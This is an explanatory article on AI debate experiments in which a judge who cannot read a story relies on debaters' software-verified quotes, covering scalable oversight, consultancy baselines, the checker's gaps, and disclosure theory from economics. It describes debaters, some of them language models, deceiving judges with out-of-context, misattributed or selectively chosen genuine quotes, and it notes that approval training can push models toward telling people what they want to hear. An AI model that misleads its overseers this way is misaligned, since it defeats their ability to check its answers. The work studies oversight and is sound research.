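# Verified quotes in AI debates about a text the judge cannot read

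## What is a hidden-passage debate?

A hidden-passage debate is a kind of experiment in AI safety research. Two debaters read a text, usually a short story, and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge cannot read the text and has to pick the right answer from the debaters' arguments and the short extracts they quote. In most versions, software checks each quote against the text and marks the genuine ones as verified. Debaters and judges can be people or language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), in any combination.

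The experiment stands in for what researchers call the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise an expert who knows more than you do and may not be honest. Developers train language models partly by having people compare or rate answers, then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. This works well enough while the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Once the model knows things they don't, training may reward answers that only sound right, and the raters will have no way to notice. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic compared the problem to a criminal trial, where the court doesn't take either side's motives on trust and has the two sides argue over the evidence.

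### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of having AI systems debate for this purpose. In its game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and a human judge decides which one said more that was true and useful. One system's win is the other's loss, and training would reward each for winning.

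Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that both sides think will decide the matter, not every consideration about the two places.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who makes a false statement gives the opponent a winning reply, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds is an empirical question for each setting. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes one way it can fail. In debates over physics puzzles that Beth Barnes and Paul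 Christiano reported in 2020, a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that neither side could confidently identify the faulty one, though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be much of a problem in debates about a story.

The proposal also has a mathematical basis, which explains why a weak judge might cope. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice can also state how many are below half a million, which gives the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and so on. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

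Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In the analogy, the judge can only do computations that take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one expert presents an answer with supporting evidence, this judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

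"Perfect" is a demanding condition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed new protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

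### Why hide a text?

To find out whether debate helps a judge, experimenters need questions that they can answer but the judge can't answer alone. The general design is called sandwiching. A judge tries to get correct answers with help from an expert who knows more, and the experimenters use the true answers only for scoring. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Michael and colleagues describe their debates as a variant in which skilled people, standing in for future AI systems, play the experts.

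Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to build the sandwich. The debaters have read the story and the judge hasn't, but they may otherwise be equally clever. The experimenters also know how large the gap is, because they control how much of the story the judge can see. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two sides together could quote at most 500 characters per round from stories that averaged 27,700 characters, or about 1.8%. The limit is necessary because, as Bowman noted in his talk, if a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore the argument.

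Hiding the passage creates a gap in information, because the debaters have a text the judge lacks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, distinguish this from a gap in ability, where the debaters reason better than the judge. They recommend using an information gap to test models up to the level of GPT-4, since a judge without the text has to rely on the debaters, while a judge who shares their knowledge can ignore them. A future AI system might well have both more information and more ability than its supervisors, and a hidden passage reproduces only the gap in information.

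The 2018 proposal already allowed for hidden material. For questions about things too big to show to a person, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the whole internet, Irving and colleagues proposed letting the debaters reveal small parts, as long as what they revealed was impossible to fake. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In their small experiment, two programs each revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, and verified quotes later served the same purpose in debates about text.

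The story debates also differ from the original game in other ways. The experimenters assign the two answers, so one debater is always right and the other always wrong, whereas Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose. The judge reads the full exchange instead of ruling only on one last sub-question. Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses, reasoning that honest people misread stories too.

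### The stories and the questions

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The average text is 5,159 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The science fiction stories used for debates are longer, with an average of 6,300 tokens for Michael and colleagues and a median of about 7,000 for Khan and colleagues. Bowman estimates that reading one takes between 20 and 45 minutes.

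Pang and colleagues hired writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text and write questions with four possible answers. Two groups of annotators then tried the questions:

- The timed annotators, five per question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer.
- The untimed annotators, three or five per question, read the whole text first. They also rated whether the question had one clear answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong answer was the best distractor, meaning the most plausible of the three.

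The HARD subset consists of the questions that most timed annotators got wrong, about half of the total. Pang and colleagues threw out any question that most untimed annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, so a HARD question should be difficult to answer by skimming but still have a definite answer.

The debate experimenters filtered the questions further. Michael and colleagues kept HARD questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues applied a similar filter, required all untimed annotators to agree that the question was clear, and removed by hand any question that stops making sense with two options, such as one with the answer "all of the above". Both groups then cut the four answers down to the correct one and the best distractor. A strong distractor matters because the debater on the wrong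 side needs evidence to cite, and a long story usually contains some passage that seems to support a tempting wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that language models, which developers train to be honest, often concede when they have to defend a plain falsehood.

Old science fiction suits these debates because the events are invented, so knowing about the world helps judges little. Most of the stories also date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges will have read them. When Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before any argument, it lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The choice is less reliable when the judges are language models, because the stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues warn that a model may have seen them in training.

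The dataset has other flaws. In one of the published debates, neither answer was right. The story's Red and Green doctors practise medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "blood, brain" and "unknown". The questions may also depend on only a small part of each story. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests that reuses 202 of them, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. The untimed annotators' ratings of how much text a question needs are consistent with this. In the HARD subset, 81.3% of their ratings were for at least a long paragraph or two, but only 26.1% were for a third of the text or more. This suits debate, because a debater has some hope of quoting the part that matters if a paragraph or two can settle the question. An answer that depended on the whole story would be much harder to show in extracts.

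### Consultancy and the two baselines

A judge may do well after a debate for reasons other than the debate, so the experiments need a baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. The judge talks with a single expert, the consultant, who has read the story and argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge knows these odds and can ask questions. To keep the amount of text equal, the consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as each debater.

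The even split keeps the comparison fair. If consultants were right 80% of the time, a judge who believed every consultant would score 80% without weighing any evidence. With an even split, that judge would score 50%, the same as a judge who guesses between the two answers in a debate.

Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. In both, a person who can't check the facts responds to one expert who aims to satisfy them. A model trained on approval may drift into telling people what they want to hear, while the expert in consultancy has instructions to mislead in half of the cases. Consultancy is therefore harsher than ordinary use of a chatbot, which might be right far more than half the time. Beating consultancy shows that an opponent helps when the expert may be trying to deceive, which is a narrower result than beating the chatbot.

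Two further measurements mark the floor and the ceiling. The naive baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the two answers. It should sit near 50%, and a much higher figure suggests that the judge has seen the story before or that the wording gives the answer away. The expert baseline is the judge's accuracy with the full text. For people, Khan and colleagues borrowed the figure of 89% that Pang and colleagues had measured on HARD questions, and treated it as a lower bound because their own selection was cleaner. They also report how much of the distance between floor and ceiling a method covers:

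(accuracy with the method − naive baseline) ÷ (expert baseline − naive baseline)

If the naive baseline were 50% and the expert baseline 90%, a method that brought judges to 80% would recover three quarters of the gap.

### One debate, round by round

Khan and colleagues published a short example in which two language models debate before a human judge. The story is about a boy named Eddie, and the question is who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, Teena is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In the distractor, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

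In the first round, debater A quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and then, after most of a morning's searching, suggesting that they eat their sandwiches and go home. Debater B quotes a line that places the hike in the foothills beyond the college, then Eddie's long explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. Eddie does give Teena this explanation in the story, and someone who read only B's argument could easily believe it.

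In the second turn, Debater A points out what B left out, that the explanation comes later, at dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie to say what a radioisotope is. B answers that the hike was also an educational journey and quotes more of the same lecture. In the last round, A repeats that B has the order of events wrong. B falls back on arguing that Teena keeps learning from Eddie throughout the story, so the timing doesn't matter much. The judge chooses A with 85% confidence and gives the dinner conversation as a reason.

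Michael and colleagues published an example of the same question argued with and without an opponent, this time with people in every role. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge must decide whether Pashkov wants trouble for the Americans or a scapegoat for his own plans. The second answer is correct. In the debate, one side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favors any disturbance near the United States. The other side quoted a later scene in which he plants an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

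In the consultancy, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer kept using the line about disturbances and never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge was suspicious, asked what a debater on the other side would cite, and requested the story's opening and closing lines. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might still be hidden. Michael and colleagues say they picked these transcripts by hand, so the pair illustrates how an opponent can help but doesn't show how often one does.

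## How does the tool check and mark a quote?

A judge who has never seen the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so software checks the quotes. It works much like the "find" function in a word processor, matching words without regard to their meaning.

Guaranteed quotations came before the debate tools. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind language model that supports its answer to a question with an extract from a web page. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, also worked on it. While GopherCite is quoting, the system only lets it produce text that occurs in the source, so it cannot misquote. The debate tools check quotes after the model has written them, so a debater can misquote the story and the judge can see that it has. GopherCite also has no opponent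 to argue that a different extract would point to a different answer.

### Searching for an exact match

Khan and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. Their debaters are language models, and each argument goes through five steps:

1. The debater writes its argument and puts a pair of tags around any words it has copied from the story. Tags are labels, like those in the code of a web page, that show where a piece of text begins and ends.
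2. The software makes simplified versions of the quote and of the story, with all letters in lower case and no punctuation.
3. It searches the simplified story for the simplified quote, which has to appear there as one unbroken run of words.
4. If the search finds the quote, the software replaces the debater's tags with tags that mean "verified". If not, it uses tags that mean "unverified".
5. The argument joins the transcript with these marks in place, and the judge and both debaters can read it.

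The software checks only text inside the debater's tags. If a debater uses ordinary quotation marks instead of tags, the words reach the judge unmarked, whether or not they are genuine.

In one of the stories, Paul, a visitor from another planet, says, "Humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy." Suppose a debater copies this sentence but leaves out the capital letter and the full stop. Step 2 removes both differences, so the search succeeds and the tool marks the quote as verified.

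Suppose the debater writes "luxury" where the story has "delicacy". The simplified quote no longer occurs in the story, so the software marks it as unverified. Although the meaning has barely changed, the quote gets the same mark as a sentence the debater made up, because the software doesn't measure how close a quote is to the original.

A quote also fails if the debater drops words from the middle. "Humanoid flesh is a delicacy" uses only Paul's words, in the right order, but the story has "considered quite" between "is" and "a", so the search finds no unbroken match. Marking the gap with three dots doesn't help, because step 2 removes them. The debater can avoid the problem by tagging the two halves as separate quotes.

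A debater can drop words from either end of a quote, because what remains is still an unbroken run of the text, so "Quite a delicacy" passes. If a character said that nobody thinks Paul is a spy, a debater could quote "Paul is a spy" and get the verified mark. Removing the punctuation opens another small gap, since a debater could change a character's question mark to a full stop and the quote would still match.

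A verified mark is therefore very good evidence that the words are in the story, but an unverified mark is much weaker evidence that they aren't, because the debater may only have made a copying error. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) gives an example from debates with a similar tool. The debaters argued over whether a character named Dan brought his companion Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer was the prison. The debater for the prison quoted the passage where Dan and Blote's machine passes through a barred door and Dan remarks that this is where people "do time". The software marked this quote as unverified, probably because of a copying error, but marked every quote in the argument for the factory as verified. A judge who disregarded unverified quotes would have missed the best evidence for the correct answer.

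### Instructions to debaters and judges

The marks only matter if the judge knows what they mean and the debaters want their quotes verified. Khan and colleagues tell each debater that an external fact checker will examine its quotes and that the judge will deduct points for unverified ones. They also tell it to use new quotes instead of repeating old ones, and to point out when its opponent has offered none. The marks appear in the transcript from the next round on, so a debater can also attack a quote that failed the check.

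The marks also affect which arguments reach the judge. In many of these debates, the debater model writes several candidate arguments, the software marks their quotes, and a second model picks the argument it finds most persuasive. The second model can't see the story either and is instructed to distrust unverified quotes, so a candidate with a failed quote should be less likely to be picked. In some runs, Khan and colleagues added a critic model that can see the story. Among other tasks, the critic points out unverified quotes and suggests exact ones, and the debater then rewrites its argument. The critic also sometimes misquotes the story.

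The judge's instructions divide quotations into three groups:

- Quotes with verified tags match the story directly.
- Quotes with unverified tags don't match it, and the judge should not trust them.
- Words in plain quotation marks count as unverified, and the judge should not trust them either.

The instructions end by repeating that the judge should not trust unverified quotes. The repetition is there because language models acting as judges can disregard the marks if the instructions aren't firm enough. Before answering, the judge must also consider whether the verified quotes give it reason to trust each debater's arguments. Radhakrishnan's instructions are similar but slightly milder, describing unverified quotes as "less trustworthy".

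The web page that Khan and colleagues built for human judges replaces the tags with colors, green for verified quotes and yellow for unverified ones.

### Four versions of the tool

Khan and colleagues modelled their tool on Radhakrishnan's. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) adapted both tools in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The tool that Michael and colleagues built for human debaters works differently.

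| Experiment | How the debater quotes | What the judge sees | Limit on each debater's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Selects a stretch of the story | Highlighted quotes, also listed in story order | 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation |
| Radhakrishnan | Copies words between quote tags | Verified or unverified tags | No limit on quotation |
| Khan and colleagues | Copies words between quote tags | Verified or unverified tags, or colors for human judges | 150 words, including quotation |
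| Kenton and colleagues | Copies words between passage tags | Verified or unverified tags | 150 words, including quotation |

The published transcripts of the human debates record where each quote starts and ends in the story. This suggests that the debaters selected text from the story instead of typing it out. If so, they could not misquote by accident, and the tool did not need a mark for unverified quotes. The tool highlights the selected words in yellow, the color that Khan and colleagues later used for quotes that failed verification. The debaters could still paraphrase or misdescribe the story in their own words, which the tool does not highlight.

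The judge's screen also has a side panel that lists all the quotes so far in story order. The panel gives the judge a rough idea of the sequence of events and of how much text lies between two quotes, which the tags don't show. In the debate about why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans, the judge saw that one side had quoted two nearby passages, so the judge asked for everything between them. The judge eventually chose the right answer and gave as one reason that all of the winning side's evidence came later in the story than the other side's.

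Michael and colleagues also ran debates with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. GPT-4 can't select text on a screen, so it marked its quotes with tags. The researchers warned it in its instructions that any inexact quote would lead to immediate disqualification.

Radhakrishnan checks quotes with a regular expression, a pattern used to search text. He calls this check "somewhat strict" and notes that it marks a quote as unverified even if the model made a harmless error. His debates were shorter than the others. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, so neither could respond if the other's quote failed the check.

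Kenton and colleagues also use a regular expression, but they renamed the tags from "quote" to "passage", which doesn't affect the software's check. They did this because models asked for quotes often took this to mean dialogue and extracted only lines spoken by characters. From articles with no characters, the models sometimes extracted nothing. This mattered more to Kenton and colleagues than to the others because they also tested debate on factual articles.

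### Why limit the amount of quotation?

Without some limit, the debaters could end up showing the judge the whole story. Michael and colleagues guard against this in two ways. Under their cap of 500 characters per round, the two sides would need about 55 rounds to reveal everything. To discourage long debates, the scoring takes points from the judge for each extra round:

score = log₂(probability the judge gave to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

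Before the deduction, a judge who is certain of the right answer gets 0 and a judge who says 50% gets −1. The deduction for 55 rounds would be about 2.75 points, so even a judge who had by then read the entire story and was certain of the right answer would finish well below one who said 50% at the start.

Debaters quoted far less than this in the actual debates. Human debaters together quoted an average of 362 new characters per round, and the debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, which comes to roughly 980 characters, or 3.5% of a story.

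A cap can also be too tight. In pilot tests, Michael and colleagues found that shorter limits sometimes made it hard to put together a complete argument, while debaters didn't always use up longer ones. Even the limit they chose could be too short. When the judge in the Pashkov debate asked for the missing text, the debater replied that it was too long and quoted as much as would fit. The quote ended partway through the Cubans' order for ammunition.

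Khan et al. and Kenton et al. set no separate limit on quotes. Their limit of 150 words per argument covers both quotes and commentary, so a debater who quotes more has less room to explain. Two debaters can write 900 words in total over three rounds. If they wrote only quotes, they could show the judge perhaps a sixth of a typical story, a much looser limit than the human debaters had.

Khan and colleagues introduced the word limit partly because language models acting as judges tend to favor longer arguments. The software generates extra candidate arguments and rejects those outside a range of 70 to 150 words. If too few remain, it shortens the ones that are too long. When the cut falls in the middle of a quote, the software adds a closing tag so that it can still check the remaining part. An exact quote will still pass after it is shortened, because the remaining words are an unbroken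 run from the story.

Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much the debaters could quote. Because he was training them to win, they might have learned to quote more and more of the passage, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant throughout training. He would have added a penalty or a stricter rule if it had risen sharply or if a debater had tried to quote the entire passage.

### What does a verified mark leave open?

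A verified mark means only that the quoted words occur somewhere in the text, not that a particular character says them. In the debate about the visitors in Tangier, the question is what Paul is doing there. He is looking for a source of protein, while the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater on the wrong side quoted the narrator's description of his own job and claimed that Paul had said it. The quote passed the check because its words match the story. The judge complained that no verified quote included anything like "said Paul". Khan and colleagues note that the word limit prevented the debaters from quoting the whole conversation, though they think a better choice of extract could have settled the matter.

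The mark also doesn't show where in the story the words come from, so the debater in the earlier example could present what Eddie said about isotopes at dinner as something he said on the hike. Debaters arguing for the correct answer misplace quotes too. In one of Radhakrishnan's debates, the correct answer is that a character named Johnny is amused by the elderly Mrs. Perkins. The debater arguing for it quotes a line in which Johnny laughs and asks her a question, and uses it twice, as his reaction to two different tricks of hers. Both copies have the verified mark, but at least one is misplaced unless the story repeats the line word for word. The side panel in the human debates would have shown the judge where the line occurs.

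Two debaters can draw opposite conclusions from the same verified words. Another of Radhakrishnan's debates concerns a magazine article about whether an American president could have a secret affair. The judge must decide whether the most foolproof plan is to use a hotel room with a connecting door or to get the wife's permission. Both debaters quote the article's conclusion that an affair "is just barely possible in 1996" but would be very risky. One argues that this makes the hotel plan the best of a bad set of options, while the other argues that it shows the president needs permission. The software verified the quote both times, leaving the judge to work out which reading is right.

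The mark also does not show whether a debater has left out something important. The consultant who misled the judge about Pashkov could quote the story accurately without mentioning the invoice that Pashkov planted in the stolen car. An opponent can supply the missing passage, but the software cannot detect that it is missing.

Some true statements about a story can't be matched to any words in it. In one of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the consultant correctly argues that an organization in the story prevents crime through surveillance, shaming and psychological treatment, not brain implants. The judge twice asks for proof that there are no implants. The consultant can only list the methods the story mentions and say that implants aren't among them. A search for the word "implant" might have helped settle the question, but these tools only confirm that words are present, so a debater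 can't use them to show that something is absent.

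## Why should a verified quote help a judge who cannot read the source?

Khan and colleagues say they included a quote tool because, without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

In the story, Eddie explains isotopes at dinner, not on the hike, which was a problem for the debater on the wrong side of the question about him and Teena. If no software checked the quotes, this debater could invent a few lines in which Eddie lectures Teena on the way up into the foothills. The opponent could object that the story has no such scene, but the debater could say the same about the dinner. The judge would know that one of them was lying, but not which one. The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie would fail here, because the refutation would be another assertion that the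 judge can't check.

A judge who can ask questions might catch an invented scene that contradicts something else in the debate. But a debater that can read the whole story can invent lines that fit well, and three rounds of 150 words leave little room for cross-examination.

### The argument in steps

The case for verified quotes depends on six premises:

1. The judge learns about the story only from the debaters.
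2. Without a check, either debater can invent a passage that looks as good as a real one, so a quotation tells the judge nothing.
3. With a check, a debater can leave passages out but can't make them up.
4. The story contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one.
5. The debaters want opposite verdicts, so when one would rather leave a passage out, the other usually wants to show it.
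6. The debater with the right answer finds the best passage and has room to quote it, and the judge understands it.

If all these conditions hold, the judge sees the decisive evidence and picks the right answer. The experimenters can arrange some of these conditions by hiding the story, running the software and assigning opposite answers. They can't guarantee that a short extract will favor the right answer, that the debater will find it, or that the judge will read it correctly.

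The argument also applies beyond stories. Khan and colleagues expect any useful form of debate to need evidence that the judge can trust, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. But they point out that a model may have learned things in training that it can't easily cite and that no tool can easily verify.

### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Economists studied this distinction long before AI debate existed. They call claims "cheap talk" when the speaker can make them freely and the listener can't check them. In a game of verifiable disclosure, by contrast, the speaker can stay silent or be vague but can't say anything false.

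Unverified claims can be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things, as when a friend recommends a restaurant. But debaters want the judge to pick their answer whether or not it is true. If a certain kind of unverified argument made judges more likely to believe a debater, both sides would use it, and it would no longer help the judge tell which side is right.

A ban on lying doesn't fix this on its own, because a speaker can mislead without lying. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a seller whose gasoline has an octane content of 89. The seller can truthfully say that the content is at least 70, at least 85 or at most 89.

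Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that self-interest can still lead such a seller to reveal everything. In the model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. His commission grows with how much the buyer purchases.

The reasoning is known as the unravelling argument. Suppose the product is of high, medium or low quality. A salesman with a high-quality product will prove it, because no other report would make the buyer want to buy more. The buyer can then infer that a salesman who stays vague doesn't have a high-quality product. A vague salesman's product could then be medium quality at best, so a salesman with a medium-quality product also gains by proving it. That leaves only the low-quality product, so the buyer takes every vague report to mean low quality.

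Milgrom's proof compares two estimates that the buyer might make of the quality, one from the full data and one from the salesman's report. Since the salesman could always disclose everything, he will only choose a report that does at least as well for him:

estimate from the full data ≤ estimate from the report

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, so the two sides must have the same average. If the left side is also never larger, the two estimates must always be the same, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing.

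This works only if the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. The judge in a consultancy could likewise assume that a consultant who offers no verified quote is arguing for the wrong answer. But two features of a consultancy don't fit Milgrom's main result.

In his model, the buyer can detect concealment, as if the salesman could prove the statement "I have reported everything I know." The judge of a consultancy can't, because a consultant may have no quote either because the answer is wrong or because the author never wrote a convenient line. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several later models with this kind of uncertainty, including Dye's 1985 model, in which a sender who has evidence can pretend to have none. Unravelling fails in these models because silence no longer proves that the sender is hiding something bad.

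The main result about the salesman also assumes that the buyer has time for all the data. Milgrom also analyzed a version where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. In the equilibrium he describes (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), the salesman reports his most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A word limit puts the judge in a similar position. The quotes in an argument are probably the best the debater could find, so the judge should not treat them as a fair sample of the story.

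### What does an opponent add?

Few people are as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer. *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015) reports a laboratory study in which people made choices using information from a biased sample. Esponda and Vespa designed it so that anyone who understood the bias could easily correct for it, but essentially nobody did so optimally.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between informed parties can protect a decision-maker who relies on them for information. They assume the information is verifiable. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary. Otherwise, competition isn't generally enough, but it can reduce the need for sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties'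 interests are sufficiently opposed.

Debate fits this last case, since one side's win is the other's loss. If a judge is about to choose the wrong answer because of a missing passage, the debater defending the right answer has a reason to quote it, so the judge doesn't have to wonder what the other debater left out. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealized civil trial. The jury starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though the two sides selected it. It still makes the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

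The protection depends on the disadvantaged side having the missing evidence and being able to show it. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) makes this condition precise with a model in which parties with exactly opposed interests each decide what study to commission, and the decision-maker sees all the results. Any party can commission a study that reveals the truth, so none has to accept a worse outcome than full revelation would give it. Because the game is zero-sum, none can get a better one either. Ravindran and Cui conclude that the truth comes out in every equilibrium for almost all preferences the parties might have.

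This result can fail when the parties have very few studies to choose from, and competition can then even reduce the information that the decision-maker gets. A debater is in a similar position because it can only quote lines that the author wrote. Even if the story contains the evidence, that evidence may be spread over too many scenes to quote within the word limit.

A short debate may also violate the assumption that a piece of evidence clearly favors one side. In *Competing with Equivocal Information*, Perez-Richet (2012) studied evidence that is genuine but can sway the decision-maker in either direction. The unravelling argument then fails, and a single sender whose evidence is likely to be favorable never discloses it. When several senders compete, they disclose all the evidence only if at least one of them has a low enough chance of holding favorable evidence. The debaters who drew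 opposite conclusions from the same line about a president's affair had evidence of this kind.

An opponent can also help the judge when nobody quotes anything. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute alone with one who hears two opposing parties. Hearing the parties was better even when the lone investigator was on average as well informed as they were, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them.

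In the consultancy about brain implants, the consultant was right that the organization used none, but couldn't prove it with a quote. In a debate, an opponent would have had to argue that the implants existed, and a story with implants in it would probably mention them somewhere. If the opponent had quoted no such line after three rounds, the judge would have had good reason to believe the debater who said there were none.

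### A worked example

Suppose 80% of stories contain one line that settles the question for the right answer, and none contain a line that settles it for the wrong answer. Suppose also that the judge has no other information, and that any debater or consultant who has a settling line quotes it.

Without verification, the debater on the wrong side can make up a quote as convincing as the real one. The judge then always sees two equally convincing quotes, has to guess, and is right 50% of the time.

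With verification and two debaters, the debater on the right side quotes the line whenever it exists. In the remaining 20% of stories, neither side has anything to quote, and the judge guesses:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The judge is therefore right 90% of the time.

Now suppose there is a single consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time. A trusting judge always accepts the consultant's answer and so scores 50%, whether or not the quotes are verified.

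A sceptical judge pays attention to whether the consultant has a verified quote. This happens only when the consultant is on the right side and the line exists, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the consultant offers no quote. These consist of the 50% in which the consultant is on the wrong side and the 10% in which the consultant is right but the story has no settling line. If the judge picks the opposite answer whenever there is no quote, the judge will be right in five of these six cases:

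0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9

| | Trusting judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant or debate, no verification | 50% | 50% |
| Consultant, verified quotes | 50% | 90% |
| Debate, verified quotes | 90% | 90% |

Verification is necessary for any gain, but it is enough only if the judge is sceptical or the debater has an opponent. Adding an opponent does not make a perfectly sceptical judge more accurate, which is what Milgrom and Roberts mean when they say that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated decision-maker.

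Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. If a judge rejects the consultant's answer in only half of the cases without a quote, accuracy is 70%. The same judge would still score 90% after a debate, because with an opponent the judge doesn't need to infer anything from a missing quote.

The opponent also makes even a perfectly sceptical judge more certain. After a debate, the judge is sure of the answer in 80% of cases and knows that the rest are guesses. After a consultancy, the judge is sure in only 40% of cases and five-sixths sure in the others. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, ignoring the deduction for extra rounds, the judge would average −0.2 points after a debate and about −0.39 after a consultancy.

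The most important thing the example leaves out is that a genuine quote can mislead. Suppose that the wrong side also has a real line that looks decisive in some stories, and that the judge can't tell it from a line that really is. If both sides or neither side can quote such a line, the judge guesses. The judge's accuracy after a debate is then:

0.5 + (share of stories with a line for the right answer − share with a line for the wrong answer) ÷ 2

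If the wrong side has a misleading line to quote in 30% of stories, accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. If the wrong side can quote as often as the right side, accuracy falls to 50%, and verification doesn't help the judge. This is a concern for the experiments because they use the best distractor as the wrong answer.

In one respect the formula understates the value of debate, because it leaves out the debaters' replies to each other's quotes. In the debate about Eddie and Teena, the opponent replied that the lecture on isotopes was out of place. In the example, the sceptical judge of a consultancy gets the same 75%, but no opponent is there to explain the misleading line.

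The 80% figure also depends on whether the line exists, whether the debater finds it, and whether it fits within the word limit. Khan and colleagues found that judges' mistakes were often due to a poor choice of quotes by the debater on the correct side. The 50% figure without verification may be too low for real debates, because an invented passage can contradict itself and some language models tend to avoid lying.

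### True pixels and a weak classifier

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, with pixels in place of quotes. They trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only four or six pixels of each image. During training, these pixels were chosen at random from the nonzero ones, which make up the digit rather than the black background. This network then served as the judge.

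In each game, an honest player argued for the true digit and a liar for a wrong one. They took turns revealing genuine nonzero pixels of their choice. Both players were search programs that could consult the judge while planning and simulated 10,000 continuations for each move.

Irving and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In one, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start, and the judge only compared that digit with the true one. In the other, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any of the nine wrong ones.

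| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures average games where the honest player moved first and games where the liar did. Moving second was an advantage. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

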